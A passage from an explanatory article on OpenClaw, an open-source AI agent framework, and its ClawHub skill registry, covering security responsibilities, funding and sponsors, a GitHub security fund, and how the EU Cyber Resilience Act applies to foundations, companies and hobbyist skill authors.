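| Skill author | Fix, update or withdraw the skill | ClawHub advises authors to declare the permissions a skill needs and to answer questions about releases |
| Registry (ClawHub) | Scan and hide skills, ban publishers | Repairing flaws in its own website, scanning, moderation and download checks |
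| Framework project | Fix the core, change the defaults | Repairing breaches of the trust boundary in SECURITY.md |
| Sponsoring company | Give money, staff or computing power | The support it has promised |
| User's employer | Decide which skills staff install and where agents run | OpenClaw advises companies to separate agents and passwords and turn on the sandbox |
| User | Choose skills, permissions and updates | OpenClaw expects one trusted person per agent |

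Under OpenClaw's moderation rules, ClawHub refuses to "maintain or patch" other people's code. This is reasonable, since a moderator who rewrote a stranger's skill could easily break it. But a registry can warn users about a flaw without repairing it. Reports of such flaws go only to the author, so other users may never learn of one the author has ignored. A note on the skill's page would help them, but moderators would have to confirm the flaw first, and the note would also show attackers where to look.

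The ClawHub registry takes responsibility for fixing bugs in its scanning, including any that let attackers hide malware, but it doesn't offer to compensate anyone who installed the malware before the fix. OpenClaw's code is under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage.

OpenClaw's rule is one trusted person per agent, and the project considers shared access to an agent's tools part of the design. A company that gives 30 employees one agent therefore takes on a risk that the project has declined to take responsibility for.

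### Day jobs, salaries and donated staff

Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs. In his talk, Steinberger said leading the foundation was like running a company with less authority over the people in it. He can't order a volunteer to fix a vulnerability on a Saturday, and he said the project needed full-time staff.

In the summer of 2026, OpenClaw announced that the OpenClaw Foundation was an American non-profit with ten named employees, six in engineering and four in operations. That is a small staff for a project that, by its own count, gains 4.5 million new agents a week. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and the others include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. The announcement gives no amounts, so outsiders can't work out how long the money would last or how much of it comes from OpenAI.

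Companies also contribute staff and services. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and a direct line to its internal security team for sharing vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's engineers have helped review reports and strengthen the code. Red Hat has a team working on OpenClaw that includes a core maintainer. OpenAI employs Steinberger, pays to run models, and provides Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws and fixes them. Convex, which provides part of the project's infrastructure, helped maintain ClawHub while the team rebuilt its security.

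All of these people are paid for their work, and their employers can reassign them. If Tencent reassigned its staff, ClawHub would keep their code but lose the people who understood it. The foundation's own staff are less likely to be moved off the work, as long as donations continue.

Sponsors tend to pay for the security their customers need. Red Hat, a founding member of the foundation, wants developers to be able to run agents on its infrastructure and calls runtime security "non-negotiable for enterprise adoption". Steinberger has written that most of OpenClaw's hardening addresses threats to agents with several users, which most people never encounter, and that some of it took features away from ordinary users. He says the team did it because the people who do face those threats run OpenClaw in production. This doesn't show that sponsors chose the priorities, and the work on ClawHub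 protects home users too. But no listed sponsor's business depends mainly on people running single-user agents at home.

### $10,000 for each of 50 projects

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund pays projects to improve their security. In its fourth session, the fund invested more than $500,000 in 50 projects, including OpenClaw and the agent toolkit LangChain, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and $2,000 after each of two security checks, at six and 12 months. The course covers threat modelling, secure coding and how to handle vulnerabilities. Projects also receive Microsoft cloud credits, which GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* valued at $100,000 per project. The first three sessions supported 138 projects, according to figures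 in GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026).

During the session, the OpenClaw team wrote an incident response plan, used more of GitHub's security tools and audited the automated workflows in its repository. The audit was sensible because the attacks on Amazon Q and Cline both began with faulty automation of this kind. Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that agents could do almost anything he asked, but that he had needed to learn what to ask for.

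GitHub says it ties the money to verified improvements, but its published results for the session mostly describe new practices and quote grateful maintainers. They don't include a count of flaws before and after, or a comparison with similar projects that didn't take part. GitHub also runs the fund and teaches participants to use its own products, so it has the same conflict of interest as other donors.

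The sum is small compared with the work. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, $10,000 buys 100 hours. Reading OpenClaw's invalid reports from early 2026, at half an hour each, would take nearly four times as long. Cloud credits can pay for running tests, but not for a person to judge whether a report is valid. The fund is therefore better suited to getting a project's basic security in order than to maintenance, which continues after the last payment.

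### What a foundation controls

Different people can control an open-source project's code, name, money and releases. The code matters least here, because the MIT licence lets anyone copy it and continue under another name. A copy doesn't come with the original name, registry or publishing accounts, and users who run the usual install command get whatever the holder of those accounts has published.

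OpenClaw's foundation raises the money and pays the staff. According to the announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", and he and a foundation employee share responsibility for publishing releases. The announcement names no board that could overrule him and doesn't say who owns the OpenClaw name or the publishing accounts. Users could see who would keep them if Steinberger and the foundation fell out from a list of what the foundation holds, like the one Anthropic published when it gave away Agent Skills.

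When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he promised on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". OpenAI has made a similar commitment. He has also spread the maintainers across several companies so that OpenAI doesn't appear to control the project.

Having several sponsors protects a project when one donor threatens to leave, provided the others could make up the money. It helps less when each sponsor supplies something different. OpenAI employs Steinberger, who makes the technical decisions, and ClawHub's verdicts come from an OpenAI model. Tencent provides maintainers for ClawHub and one of the scanners they rely on. OpenClaw could switch to another company's model, though some verdicts would change, but replacing Steinberger would be much harder. The project works with more than 30 organisations but could still depend heavily on one of them for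 a particular job.

### When free software falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

So far, everyone has taken on responsibilities voluntarily. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes some by law. It covers hardware and software supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

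Free software falls outside the Act as long as its developer doesn't make money from it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance on this exemption that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026. Charging for the software brings it under the Act. Giving it away to make money from another product can too, as can requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. A donation link doesn't, even if donations exceed the developer's costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get access.

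It is less certain whether paid support makes free software commercial. Under the guidance, offering it separately is not enough on its own, but the Act's introduction lists charging more than cost for technical support among the possible signs of commercial activity. The guidance isn't binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

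Volunteers who contribute code usually have no duties under the Act. The European Commission states that the Act doesn't apply to developers who contribute to free software that isn't under their responsibility. Under the guidance, whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. A volunteer who writes a scanner for OpenClaw therefore takes on no duties under the Act, even if the scanner fails. A project that accepts volunteers' security work can't pass its own legal duties on to them.

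### Stewards, manufacturers and the reporting deadlines

The Act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards" than for manufacturers. A steward is an organisation, never an individual, that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. A manufacturer develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name.

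| | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws; cooperate with authorities | Assess the risks, build the product securely and document both |
| Length of support | No minimum | At least five years, or the expected period of use if shorter |
| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | Report as far as it takes part in development, from 11 December 2027 | Report since 11 September 2026 |
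| Severe incidents | Report those affecting the systems it provides for development, from 11 December 2027 | Report since 11 September 2026 |
| CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) | May not use it | Must use it |
| Administrative fines | None, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* | Possible |

Many summaries give only the September 2026 starting date, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that stewards have until December 2027.

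Since September, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. After a severe incident, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into a release, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Each report goes to a national response team and to ENISA. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on sale when the duties took effect.

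The reporting deadline starts to run once an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain that a flaw is being exploited, so an unchecked claim from a stranger doesn't trigger it. This matters to anyone who receives as many bad reports as OpenClaw does. In September, ENISA's platform had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so companies need to keep their own record of it.

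The Act appears not to have changed in substance since it passed. The EU's law database marks it as changed, but the current version has the original publication date, which suggests corrections rather than new rules. In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the July guidance is part of the same effort and changed no obligation or deadline.

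### A hobbyist's skill

The office manager who gives away her minutes skill has no duties under the Act, because she earns nothing from it and, as an individual, can't be a steward. If she also sold a version with extra templates, she would be the manufacturer of the paid version, but the free one would remain outside the Act.

A skill with a script clearly contains software, but it is doubtful whether her skill would count as software if it contained only English instructions. Most skills consist largely of text that makes an agent run programs, so regulators may eventually have to decide how to treat such text.

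Free skills can also be commercial. Money-radar was free to install, but its publisher earned a commission when users followed its links. Under the Commission's interpretation, that might make the publisher a manufacturer, with all the duties in the right-hand column of the table. But a publisher willing to secretly steer people's financial decisions is unlikely to file reports with ENISA.

### A foundation that runs a registry

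The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward of the framework. It pays people to develop OpenClaw. Companies such as Microsoft also build products on the code and contribute to it regularly, which the Act treats as evidence that free software is intended for commercial use. *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, by the open-source industry association OSADL, considers the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. "very probably" stewards on similar grounds. Donations from OpenAI don't by themselves make the foundation a manufacturer, because the Act disregards how developers finance free software.

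Much of what a steward needs is already in place, including a security policy and the response plan from GitHub's course. From December 2027, the foundation would also have to report incidents such as the theft of credentials used to publish OpenClaw's releases.

It is harder to determine whether OpenClaw's sponsors are stewards. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations from steward status when they give only incidental support. Tencent provides full-time maintainers, which is more than incidental support, but it is debatable whether they "ensure the viability" of OpenClaw, as the definition requires. A company worried about being classed as a steward might give money instead of engineers, which would be bad for the project.

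The foundation wouldn't become answerable for ClawHavoc's malware just by hosting it on ClawHub, because under the Act, hosting free software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially. But the Act also lists hosting as a kind of support that a steward may give. If hosting were enough to make a registry a steward, the registry could be the steward of every skill in its catalogue. This seems unlikely, because a steward supports specific products and keeps them viable, and ClawHub does neither for most skills.

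Registries would struggle with such a duty. In December 2024, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation wrote on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list that he doubted his organisation, or any like it, could take on every project on PyPI. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that not every project needs a steward. Usually, therefore, nobody will have a legal duty to repair an abandoned skill on ClawHub. A registry that charged for skills might take on a distributor's duties, including checking for the CE mark before offering a product.

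### A company that sells an agent

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that customers install on their own computers, and the product includes OpenClaw and the minutes skill. The company is a manufacturer, and its whole product must comply with the Act, including the parts that volunteers wrote. It isn't responsible for whether OpenClaw complies on its own.

A company that uses open-source parts such as OpenClaw in its product must first check them with due care, for instance by looking at OpenClaw's record of security updates and searching databases for known flaws. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers, fix its own product, and share any patch it writes with them. This could bring OpenClaw some of the tested fixes that Steinberger has asked for, but also give his team more reports to read.

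The Act calls for "a secure by default configuration", so the company would have difficulty justifying OpenClaw's loose defaults in its risk assessment, although it can agree on different settings with a business customer for a tailor-made product. It also has to handle flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. OpenClaw is barely a year old, so the company needs a plan for maintaining the code on its own.

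If the company ran the assistant only on its own servers, the Act would generally not apply, though other EU rules on cloud services might. A paid local plugin that sends every request to its publisher's MCP server, as RADAAR's does, needs that server to work, so the server would probably count as part of the product under the Act.

Companies that sell security products face stricter checks. The Act classes software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" as an important product, which would probably include a commercial skill scanner. Building such a scanner into an office assistant doesn't put the whole assistant in that class. As of July 2026, the EU hadn't formally recognised any standard that companies could follow to show compliance.

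The Act doesn't set compensation for victims. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even if they weren't at fault, and a failure to provide security updates can make a product unsafe. A customer of this company might therefore have a claim where someone who downloaded OpenClaw for free would not.

The least settled question is who is answerable when the customer adds a malicious skill from ClawHub after the sale. The company didn't supply the skill, so it isn't one of the product's components. But the company's risk assessment must cover foreseeable use, and installing skills is one of the main reasons to have an agent. The company could limit customers to a private collection of skills that its staff had read, which would be safer but would make the company answerable for every skill in it.
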